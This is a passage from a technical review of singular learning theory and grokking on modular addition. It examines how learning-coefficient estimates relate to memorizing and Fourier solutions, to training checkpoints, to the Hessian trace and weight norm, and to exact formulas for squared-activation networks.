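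They estimated the coefficient with the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues and used the same pair of sampler settings for all five primes, which makes the estimates comparable across primes. However, they report no sweep over the settings, and they say the estimates agree with theory for an appropriate choice of settings. The absolute size of the estimates depends strongly on γ and the step size, so it is weak evidence. The shape of the growth with p is better evidence, because a convenient γ can shift a whole curve up or down but is less likely to turn a bent curve into a straight line.

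Some copies of the post have lost their formulas, and one of these affects how to read the numbers. Panickssery and Vaintrob write the chance that random weights come within δ of the best loss as

Prob(loss < δ) ≈ δ^(d/2)

and call d the learning coefficient. In the notation used here the whole exponent is λ, so their d is 2λ. They think of d as an effective dimension, the number of weights that training has to get right. They also don't claim to measure the exact exponent. In their view it carries information only for idealized networks, because the randomness of training keeps a real network from landing exactly on a singular minimum. What they want from the estimate is an effective dimension at a finite level of precision.

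### Linear growth for addition

In theory, a network of this design needs an effective dimension of at least 4p to solve modular addition. Panickssery and Vaintrob left the derivation to a later post, but a simple count gives the same figure. To handle one frequency, the network must place each of the p input numbers on a circle, which takes two coordinates per number, or 2p. It must also give each of the p candidate answers one weight for the cosine and one for the sine of the summed angle, which adds another 2p. The maps in between add an amount that does not grow with p.

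The estimates lay very close to a straight line in p, with a slope of about 8 instead of 4. That corresponds to about 184 at p = 23 and 424 at p = 53, a ratio of 2.3, whereas quadratic growth would have given a ratio of 5.3. Estimates at five primes are therefore enough to rule out quadratic growth, but not an exponent slightly above 1.

Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected to miss the theoretical value by more than a factor of ten, so they considered a factor of two a success. They suggest that the sampler explores weights in which at least two frequencies still work, which would double the count. Every network they trained had learned at least four frequencies. The geometry of the Fourier solution makes their explanation plausible. At p = 53, a single frequency separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones by only 0.007, while the frequencies k = 1 and k = 23 together separate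 them by 0.35, fifty times as much. A network would therefore need enormous weights to keep its loss low with only one frequency, but not with a good pair.

The factor of two is uncertain because Panickssery and Vaintrob do not make clear whether they doubled their estimates before comparing them with the theoretical 4p. That figure is a value of d, which corresponds to λ = 2p, while Lau and colleagues' formula estimates λ. If Panickssery and Vaintrob didn't double their estimates, the slope is four times the single-frequency value, and the explanation would need four working frequencies instead of two. The growth is linear in either case.

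Panickssery and Vaintrob repeated the experiment with three architectures. The largest had more than three times as many weights as the smallest, but the estimates were only slightly higher for the larger networks. A regular model's coefficient is proportional to its number of weights, so it would have more than tripled. Separately trained series of networks with the same architecture gave consistent results.

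The paper lists several reasons for caution. Modular addition has only p² possible examples and no randomness in its answers, so the number of examples can't grow without limit as Watanabe's theory assumes. The theory also assumes few possible outputs relative to the number of examples, but here there are p outputs for at most p² examples. The task is highly symmetric, so the results may not carry over to less symmetric ones. The networks were also trained with a large learning rate, 0.01, for relatively few steps, which left a worse final loss for primes above 50. The estimates were noisier when the loss was further from zero.

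### Why the number of frequencies hardly mattered

Training runs on the same task can end with different numbers of frequencies. Panickssery and Vaintrob call the weights that handle one frequency a circuit. They counted circuits by looking for large waves in the embedding matrix or, more reliably, by projecting the embedded numbers onto the plane for a frequency and checking whether they form a near-perfect circle. At p = 53, their largest prime, the networks had between 4 and 7 circuits, yet all the estimates were within about 10% of each other. If each circuit added its own 4p to the effective dimension, a network with seven circuits would have had an estimate 75% higher than one with four.

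A cruder way to measure effective dimension is to count the directions in which the loss has non-zero curvature. Panickssery and Vaintrob point out that this count is misleading when a network has spare circuits. If one circuit is enough, damaging any single one leaves the loss unchanged, so the count is zero. If the network needs all its circuits, the count grows in proportion to their number. The learning coefficient estimates were neither zero nor proportional to the number of circuits.

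They explain this with an idealized loss. Suppose a network has c circuits and needs at least k of them for a low loss. Let Cᵢ be the set of weights for which circuit i works, and dist(w, Cᵢ) the distance from the weights w to that set. Their loss is

f(w) = Σ_S Π_{i∈S} dist(w, Cᵢ)²

where the sum runs over every group S of c − k + 1 circuits. It is zero exactly when at least k circuits work. If k = 1, there is only one group, and the loss is the product of all the squared distances. The cross-shaped valley w₁²w₂² is the smallest example, with two circuits that each constrain one weight. Its coefficient is 1/2, the same as for a single circuit. Adding more circuits raises the multiplicity m but leaves λ alone, which is the independence that the experiment found.

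The trouble is that the slope of 8p calls for k = 2, and then the argument fails. The smallest case with a spare is three circuits that constrain one weight each, with the loss

x²y² + x²z² + y²z²

This is zero on the three coordinate axes, where two of the circuits work. Each axis has λ = 1 away from the origin, as expected for two constraints. But a network that has learned all three circuits sits at the origin, where the low-loss set contains a cube with sides proportional to ε^(1/4). The cube's volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), and a fuller calculation confirms that λ = 3/4. Panickssery and Vaintrob say it is easy to check that the coefficient at the meeting point equals the coefficient along each branch. Their claim holds for k = 1, but not for k = 2 when there are spare circuits.

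For k = 2 and c circuits, each with 4p constraints that don't overlap with those of the others, the same calculation gives an effective dimension of 4p · c/(c − 1).

| Circuits learned | Effective dimension if one circuit is enough | Effective dimension if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4p | 8p |
| 4 | 4p | 5.3p |
| 7 | 4p | 4.7p |

With k = 2, the value falls by an eighth between four and seven circuits, which a spread of about 10% could nearly hide, but it is also well below 8p. The idealized loss can therefore account for the independence or the doubled slope, but not both.

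Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge other gaps. A network with several circuits has a much lower loss than the product of its parts would suggest, so the idealized loss omits some of the interaction between circuits. They planned a second explanation based on the statistics of cross-entropy loss. They also expect the estimate to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of regularization strengths. They expect it to grow with the number of circuits if regularization keeps the circuits very small, and to degenerate if regularization lets them become very large. The evidence for independence comes from a handful of runs at p = 53, the one prime in their range above 50, where training had converged least well. These runs make strict proportionality to the number of circuits unlikely, but they can't exclude a weak dependence.

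### Random tables as a control

To measure memorization, Panickssery and Vaintrob replaced the addition table with a random commutative one, in which every pair gets a random answer but (a, b) and (b, a) get the same one. They trained on 80% of the table. Since the size of a random table doesn't have to be prime, they used table sizes that were multiples of 5, up to 40.

Up to p = 25, the estimates almost exactly matched 0.8p², the number of entries in the training set, apart from a constant offset, as if each memorized entry added one to the estimate. Beyond p = 25, the quadratic fit got worse, though the estimates stayed clearly above those for addition in the same architecture. Panickssery and Vaintrob trust the estimates most for p from 5 to 25.

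They believe that larger networks would restore the quadratic growth. Some departure from it was inevitable with the networks they used, because a learning coefficient can't exceed half the number of weights. If the embedding length and hidden width stay fixed, the number of weights grows no faster than p. Going from p = 25 to p = 40 multiplies the number of training entries by 2.6, from 500 to 1,280, but the number of weights by at most 1.6. The networks also no longer reached near-zero loss at these sizes, so the sampler started from weights that were not close to a minimum. Both problems would tend to lower the estimates for the random tables, so poor convergence alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the random tables and addition at these sizes.

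The trusted ranges for the two tasks barely overlap. The table below applies the two fitted laws, without the constant offset, to several sizes and shows where Panickssery and Vaintrob's measurements support them.

| p | Addition: 8p | Measured? | Random table: 0.8p² | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | no | 80 | yes |
| 23 | 184 | yes | 423 | no |
| 25 | 200 | no | 500 | yes |
| 40 | 320 | no | 1,280 | yes, but with a poor fit |
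| 53 | 424 | yes | 2,247 | no |

The study has no measurements of both tasks at the same p, because it used primes from 23 to 53 for addition and multiples of 5 for random tables. The closest trusted pair is addition at 23 and a random table at 25, where the random table's estimate is about 2.7 times as high. Part of that difference comes from the larger p, since the two laws differ by a factor of about 2.4 when compared at the same p in that range. The laws cross near p = 10, and if both held below that point, memorizing would have the lower coefficient on very small tables. The study has no measurements of addition networks at those sizes to test this.

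Random commutative tables also contain a rule, because the entries for (a, b) and (b, a) are the same. If the training set was drawn from all ordered pairs, as the count of 0.8p² implies, about four in five of the held-out pairs with a ≠ b have their mirror image in the training set, and a network that treated a and b alike would get those right. At p = 25, the 500 training entries would contain only about 308 distinct facts. The match with 500 then means either that the networks stored mirror images separately or that the constant 0.8 is partly a coincidence.

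### Turning the estimates back into losses

The estimator is λ̂ = nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)), so dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss during sampling, which helps check whether the sampler stayed near the solution. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used cross-entropy loss and the standard temperature, β = 1/log n, and trained on 80% of the pairs in both tasks, then n is 500 and nβ is 80 at p = 25. An estimate of 500 would then require an average rise of 6.2, nearly twice the loss of a network that assigns equal probability to all 25 answers (log 25, or 3.2).

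| Task | Fitted value | Rise in loss if the value is λ̂ | Rise in loss if the value is 2λ̂ | Loss of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, p = 23 | 184 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Addition, p = 53 | 424 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Random table, p = 25 | 500 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

On either reading, the sampled networks had forgotten nearly everything about the random table. The constant offset doesn't change this, since growth from p = 5 to p = 25 alone accounts for 480 of the 500. An estimate based on such networks reflects how much the loss rises when the table is forgotten, and gives little information about the shape of the loss near the solution.

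Erasure would also produce quadratic growth. If the sampler always moves until the network guesses uniformly, the loss rises by log p and the estimate is n · log p / log n. Because n is 0.8p², log n is close to 2 log p, so the estimate is near n/2 and 2λ̂ is near n, the number of training entries. The close agreement with 0.8p² could therefore arise without any particular geometry around the memorizing solution. A lower temperature would test this, since it would keep the sampler at weights that still fit the table. If the estimate then kept its value, the evidence for the quadratic law would be much stronger.

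The linear law for addition doesn't have this weakness. If the sampler had erased the addition networks too, its estimates would have grown about fivefold between p = 23 and p = 53, but they grew only 2.3-fold. The addition networks evidently kept part of what they had learned, and kept more of it at larger p. Even so, a loss 0.7 or more above the trained network's is far from the limit of vanishing error in which λ is defined.

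### Two datasets instead of two solutions

A network trained on a random table learns a different dataset from one trained on modular addition, so the two learning coefficient estimates are for different training losses. To compare the memorizing and Fourier solutions, both estimates must use the same loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob instead compared the learning coefficients of networks trained on two different tasks.

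They used random tables because a fully trained addition network generalizes, and theirs did so early, leaving no long memorizing phase to sample. A network fully trained on a random table can't have learned a rule, because the table has none. The substitution is reasonable if a lookup table has the same learning coefficient whatever its entries are. This is nearly true of the hand-built lookup table, where two hidden units store each pair, since changing an answer only redirects those two units to a different output.

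Trained networks store many entries in the same units, though, and how they do this may depend on the answers. Each row of the addition table is the row above it shifted by one place, so even a network that gets unseen pairs wrong might use some of that regularity to fit the training pairs with fewer weights. A partly formed Fourier circuit could also help fit the training pairs. In either case, a memorizing solution for addition would have a lower coefficient than the estimate from the random table, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower.

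Other studies of memorization also use random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares division modulo primes between 97 and 139 with random data of equal information content, counting n examples with V possible answers as n log₂ V bits. Half of the division table for p = 97, for instance, has 4,656 examples, or about 31,000 bits. That control randomizes the inputs as well as the answers, and the paper cautions that equal information content doesn't mean the inputs are arranged the same way or the training is equally hard. The hackathon control is closer to its target task in one respect, because it keeps the pairs (a, b) as inputs and changes only the answers. But it doesn't equalize the difficulty of training, as the poor convergence above p = 25 shows.

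Differences in weight scale may also contribute to the gap. Networks that memorize random answers may well need larger weights, in which case estimates with a fixed γ would examine them at a different relative scale. Panickssery and Vaintrob report neither weight norms nor estimates at a rescaled γ. A ratio of 2.4 is weak evidence by itself, because sampler settings alone can produce differences of orders of magnitude.

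The experiment supports the narrower claim that, under the same kind of noise and in the same architecture, networks that had learned modular addition lost less of their fit to the training data than networks that had memorized random answers, at least from about p = 25 upwards. The estimator detected this difference using only the training data. This is some reason to expect the Fourier solution to have a lower coefficient than a lookup table for the same sums, but testing that requires measuring both solutions on the same training set. Panickssery and Vaintrob came closer to such a test by also estimating the coefficient at checkpoints during the training of their addition networks.

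## The coefficient over the course of training

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids the mismatch between addition and random tables. The task, architecture and training pairs stay the same, so every estimate is for the same loss function. Three groups have plotted these estimates for networks that learn modular addition, and all three report that the curve resembles the test loss curve, even though the estimator uses only the training pairs.

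### Sampling from unfinished networks

Panickssery and Vaintrob trained a network on addition modulo 53, saved its weights every 60 batches of 64 examples, and ran SGLD from the saved checkpoints. They show one run with 25 equally spaced checkpoints and a second run with a different network, and they say that the curves of the estimated coefficient look similar across runs if the sampler settings stay the same.

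Most checkpoints lie on a slope, where SGLD can drift downhill and give an estimate that is too low. To prevent this, Panickssery and Vaintrob computed the gradient at each checkpoint and let the sampler move only perpendicular to it, keeping that direction fixed while sampling at that checkpoint. In the comments on the hackathon post, one of them explained that the loss at the checkpoint has zero slope in the remaining directions, so the sampler should no longer escape to a lower basin.

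For the loss −w₁ + w₂², an unrestricted sampler started at the origin drifts towards larger w₁ without end. A sampler restricted to directions perpendicular to the gradient moves only along w₂, where the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum, and estimates the learning coefficient as 1/2. In a network with thousands of weights, excluding one direction hardly changes the estimate. But the restricted sampler can still drift away if the point isn't a minimum in the remaining directions. With the loss −w₁ + w₂² − w₃², for example, it drifts along w₃ because the loss has zero slope there but curves downward.

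Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge that some instability remains. They say that estimates at unfinished checkpoints depend much more on the sampler settings than estimates at minima do, and that these estimates have no exact theoretical value. They also adjusted the temperature to get the best results, and kept the restriction partly because it seemed to make the estimates match the memorizing and generalizing stages more robustly. Because they chose the method partly to produce this match, the match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the method in advance.

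They report that the estimates correlate closely with the test loss and show when the training loss levels off and the test loss falls. One reader of the post disagreed. The test loss rises over the first five checkpoints and then drops sharply, but the reader could not see the start of generalization in the LLC curve between the fifth and tenth checkpoints. The estimate did begin to climb more steeply there, but the reader thought the falling training loss could explain that.

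The estimate is proportional to how far the loss rises above the checkpoint's own loss, which supports the objection. Suppose the noise always raises the network's loss to 4, about the loss from random guessing when p = 53. If the checkpoint's loss falls from 3 to 1, the difference grows from 1 to 3 and the estimate triples, whatever the shape of the loss around the checkpoint. The five checkpoints, 60 batches apart, also cover only 300 batches, so the run has no long stage of pure memorization in which the training loss is steady and the estimate is easy to interpret.

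### A peak, a fall and a plateau

devinterp, a software library by Stan van Wingerden and colleagues for estimating the LLC, includes a notebook that builds on the hackathon experiment. The notebook estimates the LLC of a small network throughout grokking, and the estimate again stays close to the test loss.

Singular learning theory suggests such a link but doesn't predict it, because the λ/n theorem concerns Bayesian prediction and the population loss. Also, n is fixed during a grokking run, and only the number of training steps grows. The resemblance is therefore an empirical finding that still needs an explanation.

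Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues published the most extensive curves in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) and the later version of the paper. They used a network with squared activations like Gromov's, with p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 162,816 weights. They trained it on 40% of the pairs, about 1,124, for 100,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. At each checkpoint they ran three SGLD chains with γ = 5 and a step size of 0.0001, and recorded 600 draws per chain after 100 burn-in steps. They set nβ to 30, while the standard temperature would give about 160.

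The estimated LLC rises at first and peaks after training accuracy has saturated. It then falls as test accuracy climbs, and levels off. The experiment used 100 seeds, so a lucky initialization is unlikely to explain this shape. Cullen and colleagues found a similar relationship when they varied p, the hidden width, the learning rate and the weight decay. An appendix to the paper's first version adds curves for transformer-based models trained on the same data. The exact formulas for squared activations don't cover those models, so their estimates can't be checked against theoretical values.

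The estimates are low at the start of training because an untrained network doesn't yet fit the data, so adding noise to its weights barely increases the loss. They aren't evidence that the network begins with a simple solution. The estimates rise early in training because noise does more damage once the network has started to fit the data, and this rise would probably appear whatever kind of solution the network was learning.

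The later part of the curve is easier to interpret because the slope of the loss affects the estimate less there. If the gradient has norm g and stays roughly constant nearby, SGLD at these settings moves far enough downhill to lower the estimate by about 17g². This error is large early in training, when g can be near 1 or above, but negligible once g falls to 0.01. The gradient may still be larger than that when training accuracy saturates, since the loss can keep falling after every training answer is correct, but the error should shrink steadily as the LLC peaks and falls.

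Cullen and colleagues explain the curve in terms of free energy. Early on, the optimizer mainly reduces the loss. Once little loss remains, noise in training tends to move it towards regions of larger volume, which have a lower LLC. They acknowledge that how Bayesian volume relates to stochastic gradient methods is still an open question, so the curve fits this account but does not show that volume caused the transition.

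### Comparison with the Hessian trace

A simpler measure of flatness might give the same curve as the LLC. Cullen and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, the trace measures total curvature because it is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which gives the curvature in one direction.

The full Hessian H of the network that Cullen and colleagues trained would have more than 26 billion entries. They estimated its trace with Hutchinson's method, which needs only the product of H with a vector. One draws a vector v at random, for example with entries of 1 and −1, and computes vᵀHv. The terms that mix different weights cancel on average, so the expected value equals the trace. Cullen and colleagues averaged over 100 such vectors.

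The Hessian trace and the LLC agree until generalization is complete. After that, the trace rises while the LLC keeps falling. Cullen and colleagues treat the trace only as a proxy, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in it. For example, the saddle x² − y² has a trace of zero, although it is not flat.

Some of the agreement comes from the sampler settings. With short runs and small steps, a shallow direction adds to the estimate in proportion to its curvature, while a steep one adds nearly the full 1/2. The table shows how much one direction contributes at a minimum of the loss, using the settings of Cullen and colleagues.

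| Hessian eigenvalue | Added to the trace | Added to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 |

If all the eigenvalues were 0.1 or smaller, the estimated LLC would be about half the trace, and the two curves would have the same shape. The shapes can differ only if some directions are steeper than that. For example, a network with 100 directions of eigenvalue 1 has a trace of 100 and an estimate of about 30. If it changes to 40 directions of eigenvalue 10, the trace quadruples to 400 but the estimate falls to about 20.

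The disagreement late in training therefore indicates that the estimated LLC is more than a rescaled trace. Perhaps the curvature becomes concentrated in fewer, steeper directions after the network generalizes, as in this example. The individual eigenvalues would show whether that happens. During the transition, the two measures fall together, so the LLC curve adds little to what the trace shows.

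### Learning rate and the length of the delay

Cullen and colleagues also looked at how long networks spend between memorizing and generalizing. They define a grokking severity measure, the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run of T epochs:

GSM = (1/T) · Σₓ |training accuracy at epoch x − validation accuracy at epoch x|

The GSM is defined as zero if the final validation accuracy is below 95%. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 epochs, training accuracy is 100% from epoch 1,000, and validation accuracy stays at 2% until epoch 40,000 and then jumps to 100%. Ignoring the first 1,000 epochs, the GSM is 0.98 × 39,000/100,000, or about 0.38. If the same run continued to epoch 200,000, the GSM would be about 0.19, so GSM values are comparable only between runs of the same length. A value of zero can mean that the network generalized immediately or that it never generalized.

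Cullen and colleagues found that the GSM falls markedly as the learning rate rises, with similar trends at other amounts of weight decay. Higher learning rates also go with a lower peak in the LLC. In the first version of their paper, they explain this causally, saying that larger learning rates guide training around sharp valleys and straight to a degenerate, generalizing region. In the revised version, they more cautiously describe the link as "an interpretive connection rather than a direct derivation of SGD dynamics from SLT".

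The caution is justified because the GSM is measured in epochs, and a higher learning rate moves the network further in each epoch. If a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the network follow the same path ten times as fast, the delay and the GSM would both shrink tenfold, even though the geometry along the path would be unchanged.

The lower peak suggests that the learning rate changes the path training takes as well as its speed. Moving faster along the same path wouldn't change the highest LLC on it, though it could make the peak easier to miss, since the baseline setup saved a checkpoint only every 100 epochs.

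But the learning rate might affect the peak and the delay separately. Comparing runs that share a learning rate and differ only in their random seed would help test this. If the runs with higher peaks also took longer to generalize, the LLC would explain some of the delay that the learning rate does not.

### The weight-norm explanation

When the devinterp curve first appeared online, readers asked whether a cruder measure would follow the test loss equally well. One reader repeated the run with slightly different settings, using full-batch training on half of the pairs, and plotted the weight norm. The curve had nearly the same shape as the LLC curve. Another reader got a very similar plot and concluded that the weight norm and the LLC measure essentially the same thing in this setup.

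This matters because the weight norm suggests a simpler explanation of grokking. Once the network has memorized its training pairs, the loss can't fall much further, so weight decay has more influence on the weights. If the Fourier solution fits the same pairs with smaller weights, weight decay pulls the network towards it. One participant in the discussion thought this explained the training dynamics well enough that an account based on singular learning theory wasn't obviously necessary.

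Experiments that vary the amount of weight decay support this explanation. Google's PAIR research group trained over a thousand models on a toy task with sequences of ones and zeros, with nine models for each combination of settings. Models with too little weight decay only memorized. With more, they generalized after a delay. With still more, the training and test losses fell together, until there was too much weight decay for the models to learn anything.

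Interventions on the weight norm support the same conclusion. Cullen and colleagues note that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark could suppress or induce grokking on images, language and molecules by constraining or regularizing the norm. The grokking curves described here only measure the LLC and include no comparable intervention on it.

In reply, a defender of the LLC pointed out that theory gives no general reason for it to follow the norm. The two enter the free energy in different places. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on each weight, the expansion contains

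n · L(w*) + λ · log n + ‖w*‖²/(2σ²)

along with other terms. The λ term grows with the number of examples, while the norm term stays constant. In the limit of many examples, a region with a lower λ therefore wins over one with an equally low loss and smaller weights.

This argument is less decisive for a grokking experiment, because the training set is small and fixed. With 1,124 examples, log n is only about 7, and a large difference in norm can outweigh a moderate difference in λ. Weight decay also differs somewhat from a fixed prior. Treated as a penalty of (c/2)‖w‖² added to the average loss, it is multiplied by n in the free energy, so its influence doesn't fade as the training set grows.

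The same reply gave a counterexample from another task. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer to do linear regression in context, that is, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In some later stages of training, the estimated LLC fell while the weight norm rose, so the two are different quantities even in practice.

The counterexample shows that the LLC is not always a proxy for the weight norm, but not whether degeneracy itself influences grokking, where the LLC and the norm fall together. The person who raised the counterexample guessed that in grokking the simpler solution just happens to have the smaller norm. If so, the LLC would still describe a real property of the solution that training reaches, and weight decay could be the reason training reaches it.

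For networks with squared activations, there is also a specific reason to expect the two curves to look alike. If such a network fits its training pairs exactly under an average of half the squared error, the Hessian trace is the average over those pairs of

Σⱼ [ p(wⱼ·x)⁴ + 8‖vⱼ‖²(wⱼ·x)² ]

where x is the input, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, and vⱼ its outgoing weights. Every term is a product of four weights. As a rough guide, weights that are 10% smaller make the trace about a third smaller. In shallow directions, the settings of Cullen and colleagues make the estimated LLC nearly proportional to the trace, so shrinking weights tend to lower the estimate too. The true λ doesn't depend on the scale of the weights in this way.

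Weight decay can't explain every case of grokking, because Gromov's networks grokked without it. Those runs used plain gradient descent, which adds no noise if it uses the full training set, so the idea that training noise favours larger volumes doesn't explain them either. Measuring the LLC in such a run would still be useful. If the estimate fell at the transition while the weight norm stayed level or grew, the fall couldn't be attributed to a shrinking norm.

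One could also rescale the weights to a fixed norm after every update. If the network still grokked and the LLC still fell, a shrinking norm could not have caused the fall. If the network stopped grokking, that would favour the norm explanation, although the constraint might also have made the Fourier solution unreachable.

### One path and two minima

Even a reliable drop in the LLC wouldn't show that the Fourier solution has a lower coefficient than a memorizing one. That comparison requires estimates at two minima of the training loss, but the curve gives estimates along the path from one kind of solution to the other. The plateau at the end is probably close to a minimum, but the peak may not be.

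Nanda and colleagues found that the Fourier circuit in their transformer grew for thousands of epochs while the memorizing solution was still in place. If Cullen and colleagues' networks developed similarly, those at the peak could have contained most of a lookup table and part of a Fourier solution, which could explain why their estimates were high.

The LLC can fall during training even if the memorizing solution by itself has a lower coefficient, and so is more degenerate, than the algorithmic one. Suppose a pure lookup table has a coefficient of 100 and a pure Fourier solution has 150. If the two parts use separate hidden units and both help fit the training pairs, a network that contains both might have a coefficient near 250. The LLC then falls from about 250 to 150 as the lookup table disappears. The LLC curves alone don't exclude this possibility.

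A closer comparison would start from a checkpoint shortly after memorization, before the Fourier circuit has formed. The experimenter could continue training it without weight decay until the training loss stops falling, and check that accuracy on unseen pairs stays low. That should give a memorizing solution much closer to a minimum. The experimenter could then estimate the coefficient at this solution and at the final Fourier solution, using the same training pairs, temperature and sampler settings. Both estimates would need to be repeated with γ and the step size adjusted for any difference in weight scale. Some runs might generalize anyway, since grokking can occur without weight decay, and those would have to start from an earlier checkpoint.

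*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* comes closest to such a comparison across many networks. It uses the architecture of Panickssery and Vaintrob in 500 training runs at p = 53, each on 40% of the pairs. For the 168 runs that grokked, it compares the network's LLC when it had only memorized with its LLC after grokking. A histogram shows the changes, but the text doesn't state whether the LLC usually fell. The direction is also unclear from the formulas, which define the change in free energy as the value before grokking minus the value after and then assume that this is negative. That would mean free energy increased, but the accompanying explanation describes a decrease.

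The measurement before grokking also comes from the middle of training, so it has the same problem as the peak in Cullen and colleagues' curves. The other 332 runs might have been more useful, because any that memorized the training pairs and still had not generalized by the end of training would be closer to a settled memorizing solution, with the same task, architecture and training set size as the networks that grokked. But the paper reports LLC values only for the runs that grokked.

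## Exact formulas for networks with squared activations

Cullen and colleagues derive formulas that give the learning coefficient λ at a settled solution without sampling, for networks with squared activations like Gromov's, no biases and a squared-error loss. For a network of the size they trained, the formulas give the generalizing solution a coefficient at least about three times as high as the memorizing one's, but their account of grokking needs it to be lower.

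### A network as a sum of K terms

Let x be the input, with its two one-hot vectors placed end to end to make d = 2p numbers, and let w and v be the lists of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The unit adds v_c(w·x)² to output c, which equals v_c · xᵀ(wwᵀ)x, where wwᵀ is the d × d matrix of all products of two incoming weights. Across the p outputs, the unit contributes p copies of this matrix, each multiplied by one entry of v. The symbol for the whole stack is v ⊗ (wwᵀ), and a network with K hidden units is the sum

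v₁ ⊗ (w₁w₁ᵀ) + v₂ ⊗ (w₂w₂ᵀ) + … + v_K ⊗ (w_Kw_Kᵀ)

Training such a network on modular addition means finding K terms whose sum reproduces the addition table. This is an example of tensor decomposition, which splits an array of numbers into a sum of simple terms. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies tensor decomposition mainly because of this task.

To find λ, Cullen and colleagues count the independent ways in which a small change in the weights can change the sum. If v changes by Δv and w by Δw, one unit's term changes, to first order, by

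Δv ⊗ (wwᵀ) + v ⊗ (Δw wᵀ + w Δwᵀ)

The p entries of Δv give p independent changes. The d entries of Δw give only d − 1 new ones, because lengthening w scales the whole term, which lengthening v already does. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and quartering its outgoing ones leaves its output unchanged. Each unit therefore adds at most d + p − 1 directions.

If the directions of different units don't overlap, K(d + p − 1) directions change the function, and all others leave it as it is. Cullen and colleagues prove that λ is then half the number of directions that matter, just as each squared parameter added 1/2 in the toy losses. With d = 2p, this gives

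λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53, a hidden unit has 159 weights, which supply 158 directions and add 79 to λ.

The number of independent directions stops growing once a network is wide enough. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so p of them have p · d(d + 1)/2, and no network can have more independent directions than that. The revised version of the paper uses the smaller of the two counts, and at p = 53 this limit is the smaller one from a width of 1,903. The first version changed formulas only at a width of 5,671. Between those widths, its conditions require more independent directions than exist, so the theorem there applies to no network.

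Cullen and colleagues apply the formula to the late, generalizing solution, but they replace K with the effective width, K_eff, because a generalizing solution may use only some of the hidden units. In their theorem, K_eff is the number of hidden units whose outgoing weights are not all zero.

### Memorizing with frozen incoming weights

For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues treat the incoming weights as frozen and let only the outgoing weights vary. This follows the first stage in Tian's theory of grokking, in which the outgoing weights quickly fit the labels while the incoming weights hardly move from their random starting values.

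Freezing makes the calculation easy. Each hidden unit now produces a fixed list of numbers, one for each input pair, and each output is a weighted sum of the K lists. The loss is then exactly quadratic in the outgoing weights. For each of the p outputs, the number of directions that matter is the number of linearly independent lists, which is the rank of the matrix F that has the lists as its columns. So

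λ = ½ · p · rank(F)

Random lists are independent until they fill the space that such lists can reach. If that space has l dimensions, the rank is the smaller of l and K. The paper puts l between 2p − 1 and p(2p − 1). The lower figure is the number of dimensions that the inputs themselves span. They span one fewer than 2p because the two halves of every input have the same sum, 1. The upper figure is the number of different products that squaring a combination of 2p − 1 quantities can produce. For a width between these two figures, the result is

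p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

At p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing value lies between 2,782.5 and 27,136.

Cullen and colleagues state only the bounds, but the lookup table described at the start determines the exact value. Two hidden units are enough to store any one pair, so combinations of squares can produce any list of values, and l equals the number of pairs. The full table has 2,809 pairs and the training set has about 1,124. Both numbers exceed 1,024, so the value is exactly pK/2, or 27,136.

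Calling this the coefficient of the memorizing solution is problematic for two reasons. The first version of the paper assumes that the frozen network fits the whole table, including the pairs left out of training. Such a network would get the unseen pairs right, so it wouldn't be a memorizing solution in the usual sense. Also, a frozen network of the baseline size couldn't fit the whole table, since each output would have only 1,024 adjustable weights to meet about 2,809 conditions. It couldn't even reach zero loss on the 1,124 training pairs. It might still give the correct answer the highest score on every training pair, but the theorem requires an exact fit.

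The other difficulty is that freezing changes the model. The memorizing value leaves out 108,544 of the baseline network's 162,816 weights, because it is calculated with all the incoming weights fixed. A unit adds p/2 to λ when its incoming weights are frozen and (3p − 1)/2 when they are free. If both solutions use the same units, freezing alone therefore makes λ almost three times as high for the late solution as for the memorizing one.

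### The order at p = 53

The table gives the values for the baseline network, together with some simple counts that help to judge them.

| Quantity at p = 53, K = 1,024 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Late solution, all units active | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Half the number of weights | 3pK/2 | 81,408 |
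| Half the number of outputs on all pairs | p³/2 | 74,438.5 |
| Half the number of outputs on 1,124 training pairs | pN/2 | 29,786 |

Taken at face value, the formulas make the memorizing solution the more degenerate one, so free energy would favour it at equal loss. Cullen and colleagues need the opposite order to interpret grokking as a move to a basin with a lower coefficient. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) may omit this detail. It describes a singular-learning-theory account of grokking, apparently this one, as ranking the memorizing and generalizing basins by their coefficients.

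A small effective width would restore the order. The late value is 79 · K_eff, which is below 27,136 for up to 343 active units, about a third of the network. It falls below the lower bound of 2,782.5 only with 35 or fewer active units, which is too few by the paper's own estimate. The paper estimates that representing modular addition takes a width of about 2p − 1, or 105, and at that width the late value is 8,295.

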